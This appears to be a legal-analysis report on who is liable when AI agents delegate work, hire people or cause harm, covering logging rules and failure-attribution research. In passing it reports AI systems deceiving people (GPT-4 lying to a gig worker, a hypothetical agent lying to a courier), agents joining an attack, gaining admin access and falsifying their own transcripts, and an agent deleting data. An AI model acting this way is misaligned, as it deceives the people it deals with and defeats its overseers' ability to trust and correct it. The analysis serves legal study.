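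Srinivasan doesn't define "primary responsibility" in the presumption, so this example assumes that the maker, as developer, owes the whole sum unless it can prove the others' fault. If the maker has no records, it pays $900,000. If its records establish everyone's share and several liability then applies, it pays $360,000. Good records would save the maker $540,000, which gives it a strong reason to keep them, but they would leave the exhibitor $360,000 short. A legislature could avoid this shortfall by applying joint and several liability once a developer has rebutted the presumption.

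The presumption would also work badly if the maker had bought its orchestrator from a vendor. The vendor would have to answer for the fire, although it had never heard of the battery and may not have decided which outside agents its software could hire. It would be better to apply the presumption to the company that enabled outside hiring, which would often be the deployer.

Tomašev and colleagues propose instead that claims normally follow the chain of contracts, with the maker claiming against the broker and the broker against the carrier. They also suggest a "liability firebreak" for long chains, where nobody can expect the person who set the task to check every agent. At the firebreak, an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

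Firebreaks are contract terms, so they couldn't take away the exhibitor's own claims. The table shows what would happen if a statute had extended them to outsiders and released the companies further down the chain. If the maker's orchestrator assumes liability when it hires the broker, the maker pays everything. If the broker's agent assumes liability when it hires the carrier, the broker owes $540,000 for its own share and the carrier's, but the exhibitor receives none of it.

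A firebreak could therefore encourage companies to route work through an intermediary that accepts every risk but has no assets. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by having agents post a bond before they start work. But in an example bid in their paper, the bond is 50 cents for a five-dollar job. A freight broker's bond on that scale would be far too small to pay for a fire. For a firebreak to protect strangers, the company behind it would need insurance based on the possible damage rather than the price of the job.

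If the broker's agent had stopped for fresh authority and asked whether the crate could travel as ordinary cargo, the manager might well have remembered the battery, and this might have prevented the fire. A2A already lets an agent stop this way by putting the task into a state called "authorization required" and explaining what it needs. If the caller is also an agent, it can pass the request further up until it reaches a person. Ghumare points out that entering this state doesn't itself authorise anything.

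But companies could also use these requests to shift blame. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them with little thought, and that a company may put a human into the chain just to absorb liability. If the broker's agent had asked the manager only to approve a carrier, the manager's approval would not have made the fire less likely. A court should accept fresh authority as a defence only when the request made the relevant risk clear.

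## AI agents that hire people

Some jobs, such as packing a crate or checking that a shop exists, need a person. RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for such jobs. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that its founders built it in a day and a half.

### How an agent hires someone

An agent can open its own account with a name and an email address. It doesn't need a human operator to do this, according to Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of the company's guide for developers, but an operator can link the agent to their own account instead. The agent can then search profiles by skill and price, message people, post a job and accept applicants. A sample listing in the guide offers ten people $75 each to hold promotional signs in Times Square for two hours, preferably in bright clothing.

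RentAHuman's customers set the task, the place and the proof they want back, according to the company's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*. Most customers pay in advance through an online checkout, and the company holds the money until the customer approves the work. If the customer does nothing, the worker can still be paid automatically; in the guide's example, this happens two days after the deadline. A customer unhappy with the work can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides.

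The homepage advertises that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world". But an agent can't be a party to a contract, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that this language avoids the question of whom an unpaid worker could sue. Older platforms have clearer terms. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* make the client responsible for setting the task and approving the worker, even if the site helps choose one. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* binds anyone who uses the site, including "by automated means". Even without such a clause, the UNCITRAL model law would normally make the deployer the hirer. A worker may know only the name on the account, but tracing the payment will often identify someone.

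### How much agents use it

RentAHuman has far more workers than jobs. According to Becher, about 590,000 people had signed up by March, and there were 11,300 active listings. One of the founders put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500. The homepage now shows a count of more than 787,000 profiles. A Wired reporter who tried the site had no success even when offering to work for $5 an hour, and found that human founders were closely directing some of the supposedly autonomous agents.

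It is hard to tell how many of the customers are software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from February and found that 99 came through channels meant for programs, but the site labelled all of their posters as human. People can use those channels too, so they may have posted some of the 99. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The platforms labelled 676 as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, and those 72 appeared under only 20 account names. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings.

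A few listings do appear to come from agents. Mehta and Deshkumar describe one, from an account called "Clawdia", for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account, "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the knowledge of the developer using it. Y Combinator's profile of the company, *RentAHuman*, also mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

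Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get a gig worker on Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that a model might lie to a worker about being an AI, but not that it could hire someone on its own, because a researcher had to operate the website for it.

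### When the worker causes the harm

Suppose the instrument maker's orchestrator hires a packer through such a marketplace. The packer sees the lithium battery but ignores it, and the crate later catches fire. Unlike a software subagent, the packer can commit a wrong, so the UK taskforce's main objection to vicarious liability for AI doesn't apply. But the maker is vicariously liable only if the packer counts as its employee or something very close to one.

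American courts give most weight to the right to control how the work is done. They also consider who supplies the tools and the workplace, how much skill the job takes, whether the pay is by the hour or by the job, how long the relationship lasts, whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business, and whether the worker has their own business. A packer who works for an hour with their own tools for a flat fee looks like an independent contractor. The main argument for treating the packer as an employee is that shipping instruments is part of the maker's regular business.

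More exact instructions from an algorithm can strengthen the case for employment, as JURIST argues, but a detailed listing may only describe the result. The maker is describing what it will pay for when it asks for ten photographs of the sealed crate, but its agent is controlling how the packer works if it tells the packer which side to tape first and checks every five minutes. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings asked for photographs as proof and 19% asked for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. Only the second requirement looks much like supervision.

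California has a stricter rule, the ABC test, for wages and some other employment protections. A worker is an employee unless the hirer proves all of the following:

- (A) the worker is free from the hirer's control and direction in doing the work;
- (B) the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business;
- (C) the worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

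A packer with no packing business of their own would fail condition C, even if the agent had given them very few instructions. The test has exceptions, including one that voters approved in 2020 for many app-based drivers. It also doesn't generally determine who compensates an injured outsider, so the other exhibitor would have to rely on the common-law factors.

A contract that calls a worker an independent contractor doesn't settle whether the worker is one. Human Resources Director's *Uber can't dodge lawsuit by calling driver an independent contractor* (2026) reports a ruling that left a driver's status to a jury and put the burden of proof on the employer.

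If the packer is a contractor, the exhibitor can still argue that the maker chose the packer carelessly. Someone who hires a contractor for work that is dangerous unless done well must take reasonable care to find a competent one. If the orchestrator picked the cheapest applicant and nobody had told it to check for experience with dangerous goods, the maker may have been careless in letting it choose. But the exhibitor would also have to show that the packer's incompetence caused the fire, rather than a careless mistake that a competent packer could also have made.

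Finally, a hirer keeps some duties however carefully it chooses a contractor. In *Honeywill & Stein v Larkin* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to a curtain. The English Court of Appeal held the company liable to the cinema's owner because the work was inherently dangerous. English judges have since limited this rule to exceptionally dangerous work, so it probably wouldn't cover packing a battery. The American rule is broader and can make a hirer liable if it should have recognised that the work involved a special danger and needed precautions. The maker's manager knew about the battery, so the exhibitor would have a reasonable argument under the American rule.

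### When the worker is hurt

In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026) asks who counts as the employer if an AI agent hires someone to take pictures inside a warehouse and that person breaks an ankle there. In the United States, an employee can usually claim workers' compensation without proving fault, but an independent contractor usually can't, which is one reason classification matters. Human Rights Watch criticises major American platforms for classifying workers as contractors and so avoiding the obligations of an employer.

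California's ABC test also applies to workers' compensation, so the photographer might count as an employee for that purpose. If not, California courts presume that a hirer leaves contractors responsible for their own safety at work. However, a landowner who hires a contractor can be liable for a hidden danger that the landowner knew or should have known about and the contractor could not reasonably have discovered. If the warehouse's owner deployed the agent, knew about a rotten step and never made sure the listing mentioned it, the photographer would have a good claim.

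*Uber v Aslam* (2021) is the leading British case on work managed by an app. Uber's contracts described it as a booking agent for independent drivers, but the UK Supreme Court looked at how the work was done. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, restricted contact between drivers and passengers, and used passengers' ratings to manage the drivers. If a driver declined too many trips, the app logged them off for a while. The Court held that the drivers were "workers", a category between employee and contractor that carries rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Much of this control operated through software, and the Court treated it as Uber's.

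Courts elsewhere have disagreed about the status of similar drivers. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, and that France's top court changed its position in 2025 after Uber altered its app. Even in Britain, worker status doesn't determine who compensates an injured outsider. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), Lady Hale thought it would go too far to make vicarious liability depend on worker status.

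RentAHuman has less control over workers than Uber does, since workers list their own rates and customers set the budgets. The case for treating the platform as their employer is therefore weak. It is also weak for a company whose agent hires someone for a single errand. But if an agent running a laundromat decided who worked each shift, how fast they worked and what they earned, the laundromat's owner would look like an ordinary employer, because the agent would be doing a manager's job.

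The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) deals with automated management more directly. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is the platform's employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The authorities must look at how the work is done in practice, including any automated monitoring or decision-making. The European Commission originally proposed five criteria, any two of which would have triggered the presumption. The final directive leaves the meaning of direction and control largely to national law and EU Court of Justice case law, so people working through the same app could be employees in one country and contractors in another.

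The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, so an agent could only recommend dropping a courier.

These rules cover digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise people's work at a customer's request. RentAHuman might qualify because it holds payments and settles disputes, but a site that merely advertises workers would not. The directive's presumption would not make the customer the employer. The laundromat's staff would therefore have to rely on ordinary employment law against its owner, even if an AI agent managed them more closely than any platform did.

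### A courier and a stolen parcel

Suppose a camera shop tells an AI agent to buy used cameras cheaply and have them delivered to the shop. One seller's messages to the agent make clear that the cameras came from a burglary. The agent buys them anyway and hires a courier through a marketplace. When the courier asks what is in the parcel, the agent replies that it contains repaired cameras going back to their owner.

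Receiving stolen goods is generally a crime only if the person knows or believes they are stolen. The courier doesn't, so the courier is innocent. But under the innocent-agent doctrine, criminal law has long punished people who get someone innocent to do the physical act for them. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a young child gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although neither the nurse nor the child had meant any harm. If the shop's owner knew about the burglary, the owner could be guilty too, with the courier as the innocent agent.

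The doctrine needs a guilty person behind the innocent one, but nobody at the shop in this example had read the messages. The AI agent can't supply the guilty knowledge because it isn't a person. A court also can't treat the agent's information as the shop's under the usual rule on employees' knowledge, because software isn't a legal agent.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of the trading software had known. The software always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's expectations were a fair guide to what it would do. But the person who set up the camera shop's agent may never have considered stolen goods.

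| Who knew about the burglary | Criminal liability for receiving the cameras | Claim by the cameras' owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's owner, but not the courier | The shop's owner | Against the shop |
| The shop's owner and the courier | Both | Against both |
| No person, though the agent had the messages | Probably nobody | Against the shop |

A buyer of stolen goods generally has to return them to the burglary victim or pay their value, even if the buyer didn't know they were stolen. A courier who only carried the parcel in good faith usually owes the victim nothing.

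Leaving the messages unread doesn't always protect a shop from a criminal charge. American courts generally treat a person as knowing something if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided finding out. An owner who suspected that the cameras were stolen and told the agent not to report where they came from could be guilty. If the owner never thought about it, they were only careless, which isn't enough for this crime.

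JURIST calls this a new gap because an agent can give an unlawful instruction that its deployer never wrote or expected. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reports that the researcher Krook wants to close such gaps with offences that don't require proof of intent, including offences for AI developers. Convicting a model provider because a camera shop's agent bought stolen goods seems excessive. The civil claim already makes the shop give up its gains, and a fine for failing to monitor an agent that buys used goods would be a more proportionate way to encourage care.

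The gap is also narrower than some of JURIST's examples suggest. In one, a customer tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine, and the agent splits the work into harmless-looking errands for different workers. JURIST asks whom a prosecutor could charge. If the customer intended to stalk the person, the customer is the obvious person to charge, because that charge doesn't require any of the workers to have known the purpose.

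### Instructions to one person

Effective control is unusually easy to show in the courier's case. Under the *Tadić* rule for lone individuals, a claimant must prove specific instructions for the unlawful act. The agent gave such instructions when it told the courier which parcel to collect and where to take it, because collecting that parcel was the unlawful act. The agent hid the fact that made it unlawful, but it would be strange if deceiving the courier weakened the case for attribution. A court would still have to treat the agent's instructions as the shop's, which is reasonable because the shop deployed the agent and asked for the delivery.

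Overall control fits less well, because one courier hired for an afternoon is not an organised group. It would fit better if the agent ran a regular team of couriers, assigned their shifts and planned their routes. The shop could then be responsible for things the couriers did without orders. Effective control is usually the harder test to meet, but for one-off jobs it is the easier one, because a customer hiring a stranger has to give instructions but has no organisation to coordinate.

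Neither test helps much if the courier runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The shop chose the destination but not how the courier drove, so the cyclist's claim against the shop would normally depend on whether the courier was an employee.

### What changes when a person can refuse

People and AI agents can both refuse a bad instruction, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Unlike an AI agent, a person who carries one out can be sued or prosecuted. If the agent had told the courier about the burglary, the courier would have committed a crime by collecting the parcel. In a negligence case, a person's free and informed decision to cause harm can also free someone earlier in the chain from liability. A deceived courier has made no such decision, so the shop remains responsible.

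A victim who sues the worker may recover very little. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker, and someone earning that amount is unlikely to be able to pay for a burnt exhibition stand. If a court treats the worker as a contractor and finds that the deployer was not at fault, the victim may win only against the worker, even though others in the chain could pay.

A worker's refusal is also a weak safeguard when so many others want the work. If one courier declines because the parcel looks suspicious, the agent can hire another, and nobody at the shop may hear about it. If the courier had told a human manager that the cameras looked stolen, a court could treat the shop as having known about the warning. A deployer should therefore have its agent report such refusals to a person before hiring anyone else. Failing to do so would be good evidence of negligence if the next worker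 or an outsider were harmed.

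## What logs can prove: failure-attribution experiments and record-keeping rules

Many disputes over AI agents will depend on records, because an agent can't testify and often no human was watching it. Similarly, a courier's warning that a parcel looks stolen can help the victim in court only if somebody kept the message. The records needed depend on the legal standard.

| Standard | What the claimant must show | Useful records in the crate example |
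| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective control | Who gave the particular instruction | The manager's request and the orchestrator's brief to the freight subagent |
| Overall control | Who organised and supported the work in general | Contracts, system settings, standing prompts |
| Agency law | What the principal permitted, and whether the act was part of the task | The manager's request, each agent's permissions, earlier bookings that the maker honoured |
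| Negligence and command responsibility | What warnings people had, and whether they could have prevented the harm | Alerts, test results, staff emails, the controls for stopping an agent |

The trace matters most for proving effective control, because it may contain the only record of the brief to the freight subagent. Overall control is easier to prove, since companies keep contracts and settings anyway. These documents also help show an employer's right to control the work. Negligence depends heavily on what staff knew, and most of that evidence is in emails and test reports rather than in anything an agent wrote.

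### What a standard trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for the data that programs record about their own operation. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model, and usually includes the ID of the span that led to it. An investigator can use these IDs to arrange the spans in a tree. In the crate example, the orchestrator's run would be at the top, the freight subagent's run below it and the booking at the bottom.

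OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides for records of model calls that can include the provider, the model requested, the model that produced the response, the amount of input and output text, and the reason the model stopped. The record of a tool call normally names the tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for an agent's ID, name and version.

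The conventions make recording the text of instructions, messages and answers optional, and advise against it by default because the text is often sensitive and takes up a lot of storage. Recording what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns is also optional. With the default settings, the maker could prove that its freight subagent used the booking tool at two o'clock, but not whether anyone had told the subagent about the battery. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference in the trace. A company that may have to explain its agents' actions should choose this option.

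Srinivasan describes these conventions as essentially the tracing infrastructure that liability analysis would require. However, *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a TinyFish company newsletter, points out that the fields identify which software ran, but not who authorised it, within what limits, or whether a person approved a particular action. This is a serious gap for agency law, where disputes are often entirely about permission. Companies can add their own fields, but other companies' software may not recognise them. The format is also unfinished. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that it moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August.

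### Where the record breaks

Agent software often replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation grows too long for the model, so a company that records the text can still lose part of it. If the log keeps only the summary, and the summary doesn't mention the battery, nobody can tell from the log whether the manager left it out or the software dropped it. That could decide whether the maker has a claim against its software vendor.

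Logs can also lack the links between agents. A span records its parent only if the program passes along the parent's ID, which it may not do when one agent leaves work for another in a shared database. In the Hugging Face incident, agents sent each other messages by writing them in folder names, which an ordinary tracing tool would not have recognised as delegation.

OpenTelemetry's conventions describe what a record looks like but don't set how long anyone must keep it, and many operators save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. Claimants generally have six years to sue over damaged property in England and three in California. A company that deletes its traces after 30 days may have none left when the exhibitor's lawyer first writes.

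When one company's program calls another's, it can send its trace ID with the request. The other company may ignore the ID, and either way it keeps its own spans on its own servers. The maker's trace would therefore contain its order to the broker and the broker's reply, but no record of how the broker found a carrier. Courts can order companies to hand over records, provided the claimant knows which companies to ask. English courts can also help the claimant identify them. In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), the House of Lords made the customs authorities name the importers of a drug that infringed a patent, although the authorities had done nothing wrong. The exhibitor could seek a similar order to get the carrier's name from the broker.

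Reasoning is the least dependable part of the record. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the provider may show customers only a summary, and a model can reach a decision without writing down why. Missing reasoning damages a claim less than a lost brief does, because effective control depends on the instruction, agency law on the permission, and negligence on what people did. An agent's reasoning mainly helps show how the harm came about, for instance whether the freight subagent received the battery warning and ignored it or never received it.

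### Experiments on finding the responsible agent

Even with a good trace, someone has to work out what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm had assembled most of these systems, each for a single task, and one was a general-purpose team of five agents built by hand. The tasks were practical questions that might require browsing the web or reading files.

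Three experts looked for the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before they conferred.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could do the same job. They gave a model the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it identified a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

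One problem was that the logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that this made at least 21% of the 184 failures impossible to attribute reliably. They recorded 220 new failures from three systems, including the agents' inputs, configuration and tool logs. An AI investigator that could search these traces did much better than one that saw only outputs. In a further test, the investigator could rerun the system from a suspicious step to check whether a correction would have helped.

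*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has the best results for finding the right step in the original 184 failures. Its method works backwards from the wrong answer through the steps that supplied information for it. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It then selects up to four suspect steps and asks a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

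| Experiment | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, generated systems | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |

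Across the two groups that Liao and colleagues tested, their method identified the correct agent about 69% of the time and the correct step about 45% of the time. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which held the previous record for finding the step, scored about 70% and 40%, so the newer method is better only at finding the step. Both do far better than the methods that Zhang and colleagues first tested. Chen and colleagues used different failures and gave the investigator the correct answer to each task, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Without those answers, their full-trace results fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

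The drop in accuracy when inputs are missing is the most useful finding for a court. OpenTelemetry's default settings omit both inputs and outputs, so a default trace contains less than the experiment's reduced traces.

These numbers probably understate what the best current models could do. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and did not test their method with the strongest models of late 2026. The three newer open-weight models they tested performed worse, though, so newer models aren't necessarily better at attributing failures. Log length is another limitation, since *DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods get worse on long traces, and the longest logs from the hand-built system had only 130 steps.

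The 69% figure is an average over many logs, not the probability that the tool is right about a particular one, so it doesn't establish that a finding meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. An expert witness could also spend weeks on a single failure, question the staff and rerun the system. The tools are a sensible way to decide where to look first, but they are weak evidence by themselves.

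### Why the culprit in a trace may not be liable

The decisive error resembles what lawyers call a but-for cause, one without which the harm would not have happened. A negligence claim also requires carelessness and foreseeable harm. If the freight subagent relied on a wrong weight limit from a carrier's website, its mistake could be decisive even though a careful clerk would have trusted the same page.

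Researchers must also choose whom to blame when several agents erred. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Suppose the maker's orchestrator doesn't mention the battery, and the broker's agent, whose job includes screening for dangerous goods, doesn't ask. From the same log, Zhang and colleagues would blame the maker's agent and Chen and colleagues the broker's. A court doesn't have to choose, because it can hold both companies liable. *ASCon* (2026) comes closer to the law by allowing several faulty agents in one failure, each with its own faulty steps.

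All these methods attribute failures to a system's agents or other software components. They can't identify the person who wrote the standing prompt, granted the access or skipped the tests. At PocketOS, the trace would lead to the agent's deletion command. But before the task began, PocketOS had left the token accessible to the agent, and Railway had built an interface without a confirmation step. A court could find either company careless even if it accepted that the agent's command was the decisive error.

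Naming the wrong agent makes no difference to the victim if one company runs every agent, but it could put the wrong company in court if the agents belong to different companies. The experiments tested only the easier, single-operator situation, since the researchers ran the systems themselves and no log was cut off where another company's system began.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, and divides the duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, other than for private purposes. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is the provider of that tool, and an employer that uses it is the deployer. A company that builds a system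 for its own use can be both.

Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after sale and monitoring its use.
- Article 19 makes providers keep the logs that are under their control.
- Article 26 makes deployers keep the logs that are under theirs.

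Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

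The rules also won't cover most of the cases considered so far. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, so a tool like Workday's would need logs if employers used it in the EU, but an agent that books freight or repairs a testing environment generally isn't high-risk. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of the instructions that one agent gives another. Companies have to keep only the logs "under their control", which is reasonable because they can't keep logs they never had, but it means that each company may hold only part of the record and none has to combine the parts.

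Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a lawsuit. Mobley's complaint concerns applications going back to 2017, and logs from only the last six months would include very few of them. But keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk to applicants, because the logs contain their personal data.

### Connecting an agent to a company

A log entry naming "freight-agent-7" is of little use unless the reader can find out whose agent it was. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Srinivasan reports that the initiative treats agent identity and authentication as a core research priority, and that a NIST concept paper describes how existing identity standards could be adapted to multi-agent systems.

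OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an existing standard for access tokens, lets a token name both the person who wants something done and the software acting for them, and list earlier software in the chain. The carrier's server could receive a token showing that the broker's agent was acting after the maker's orchestrator, on behalf of the maker's manager. In a dispute over authority, this would be much better evidence than an agent's own statement about whom it worked for. But the token would show only what access the agent had, not whether the manager had asked for this shipment or mentioned the battery.

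NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies. Srinivasan objects that technology for tracing agents is being developed, but no law requires companies to use it.

### What survived of the Hugging Face events

The Hugging Face incident is a favourable case for reconstruction because one company ran all the agents and kept extensive records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by three researchers, who had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

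The messages also showed who instructed whom. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. This evidence is directly relevant to whether the agents formed an organised group, which the overall control test requires, but it doesn't show that OpenAI organised it.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted, and some ended early. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

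In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified its own record by making it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick. It found no sign that agents had altered transcripts afterwards, but couldn't rule that out. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. A judge would need to know whether the two organisations were describing the same logs. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that held the board.

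Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). No human could read them all, so the researchers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits, caught several errors and expect there were others. An ordinary claimant could hardly afford this, and the other side's lawyers would ask why a model involved in the attack had been allowed to summarise the evidence. Dubach also cautions that finding no bulk extraction in the records someone reviewed doesn't mean that nothing left the system.

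It took records from both companies to connect the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that the agents used. If either company had deleted its records that week, the link would have been much harder to prove.

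The most damaging record for a negligence claim is the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run. That advice is not in the transcripts, and METR's researchers did not examine OpenAI's response, so a claimant would have to ask a court for the staff's messages and incident reports.

### The incentive to record less

The advice of 27 June followed an alert from a monitoring tool. A company without such a tool might have had no alert, no decision and no record to hand over. If liability depends on recorded control or warnings, a company can reduce its risk by recording less. The negligence standard partly corrects this because it also covers what a company should have known, but a claimant still needs evidence of what the company could have found out.

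Courts have long dealt with missing evidence by assuming it would have hurt the party who failed to produce it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. If the maker destroyed the freight brief after the fire, a court could infer that the brief had left out the battery.

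American federal courts are more cautious with electronic records. A company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. If it fails and the records can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. In a lawsuit over Google's app store, the judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours despite its duty to preserve them. The jury could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and it found against the company. A company whose agent system deletes its messages every night could face the same problem once it expects a lawsuit.

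But these rules help much less against a company that switched logging off long before any dispute, since it had no duty to preserve records that never existed. Judges have been tougher where the law required the record. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), an employer had not kept proper records of working hours. The US Supreme Court allowed the workers to prove their hours by reasonable inference and left it to the employer to disprove the result. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman's employer had never measured the noise on its ships. The English Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain risks having the facts found against it.

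A legal duty to log would therefore also give courts a reason to hold missing logs against the company. The AI Act's duties could have this effect for high-risk systems, and Srinivasan's proposed record of every handoff could have it for agents generally. Without such a duty, a freight company that never logs its agents' messages faces little risk of an adverse inference.

The inference also applies only to the company responsible for the gap. If the broker lost its records, a court shouldn't presume anything against the maker. If the broker is insolvent, an inference against it doesn't help the exhibitor.

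A missing log is not always suspicious, since companies also delete data to protect privacy and save money. Requiring them to keep every word for six years would create a large store of sensitive material. A narrower duty would be easier to justify. For each handoff, a company could keep the brief, the permissions, any human approval and the other company's identity, and delete the rest sooner. In the crate example, these records would show where the battery warning was lost.

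## Liability without a control test: the EU Product Liability Directive and strict-liability proposals

Many claims over AI agents would fail because the claimant can't show who directed the agent or who was careless. Product liability doesn't require the claimant to show either. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

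The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this rule to software, including AI. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.) The rule applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the vendor's servers, according to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). An agent that went on sale in 2025 may also come under the new rules if an update or the system's own continuous learning later modifies it substantially, because such a modification counts as a new release on the day it happens.

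### Who is liable, and for what defect

The claimant has to find out who made the agent, not who was directing it. The directive makes several parties liable:

- the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the software, has someone else develop it, sells it under their own name or builds it for their own use;
- the maker of a defective component, if the product's manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its inclusion;
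- the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or failing them the company that warehouses and dispatches the product;
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

A distributor is liable only if the claimant asks it to name one of these parties in the EU, or its own supplier, and it does not do so within a month. If several parties are liable for the same damage, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit what they owe an injured person, so the liability caps in the PocketOS suppliers' terms would not reduce such a claim.

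An instrument maker that built its own orchestrator would be the orchestrator's manufacturer. If it bought the system, the vendor would be.

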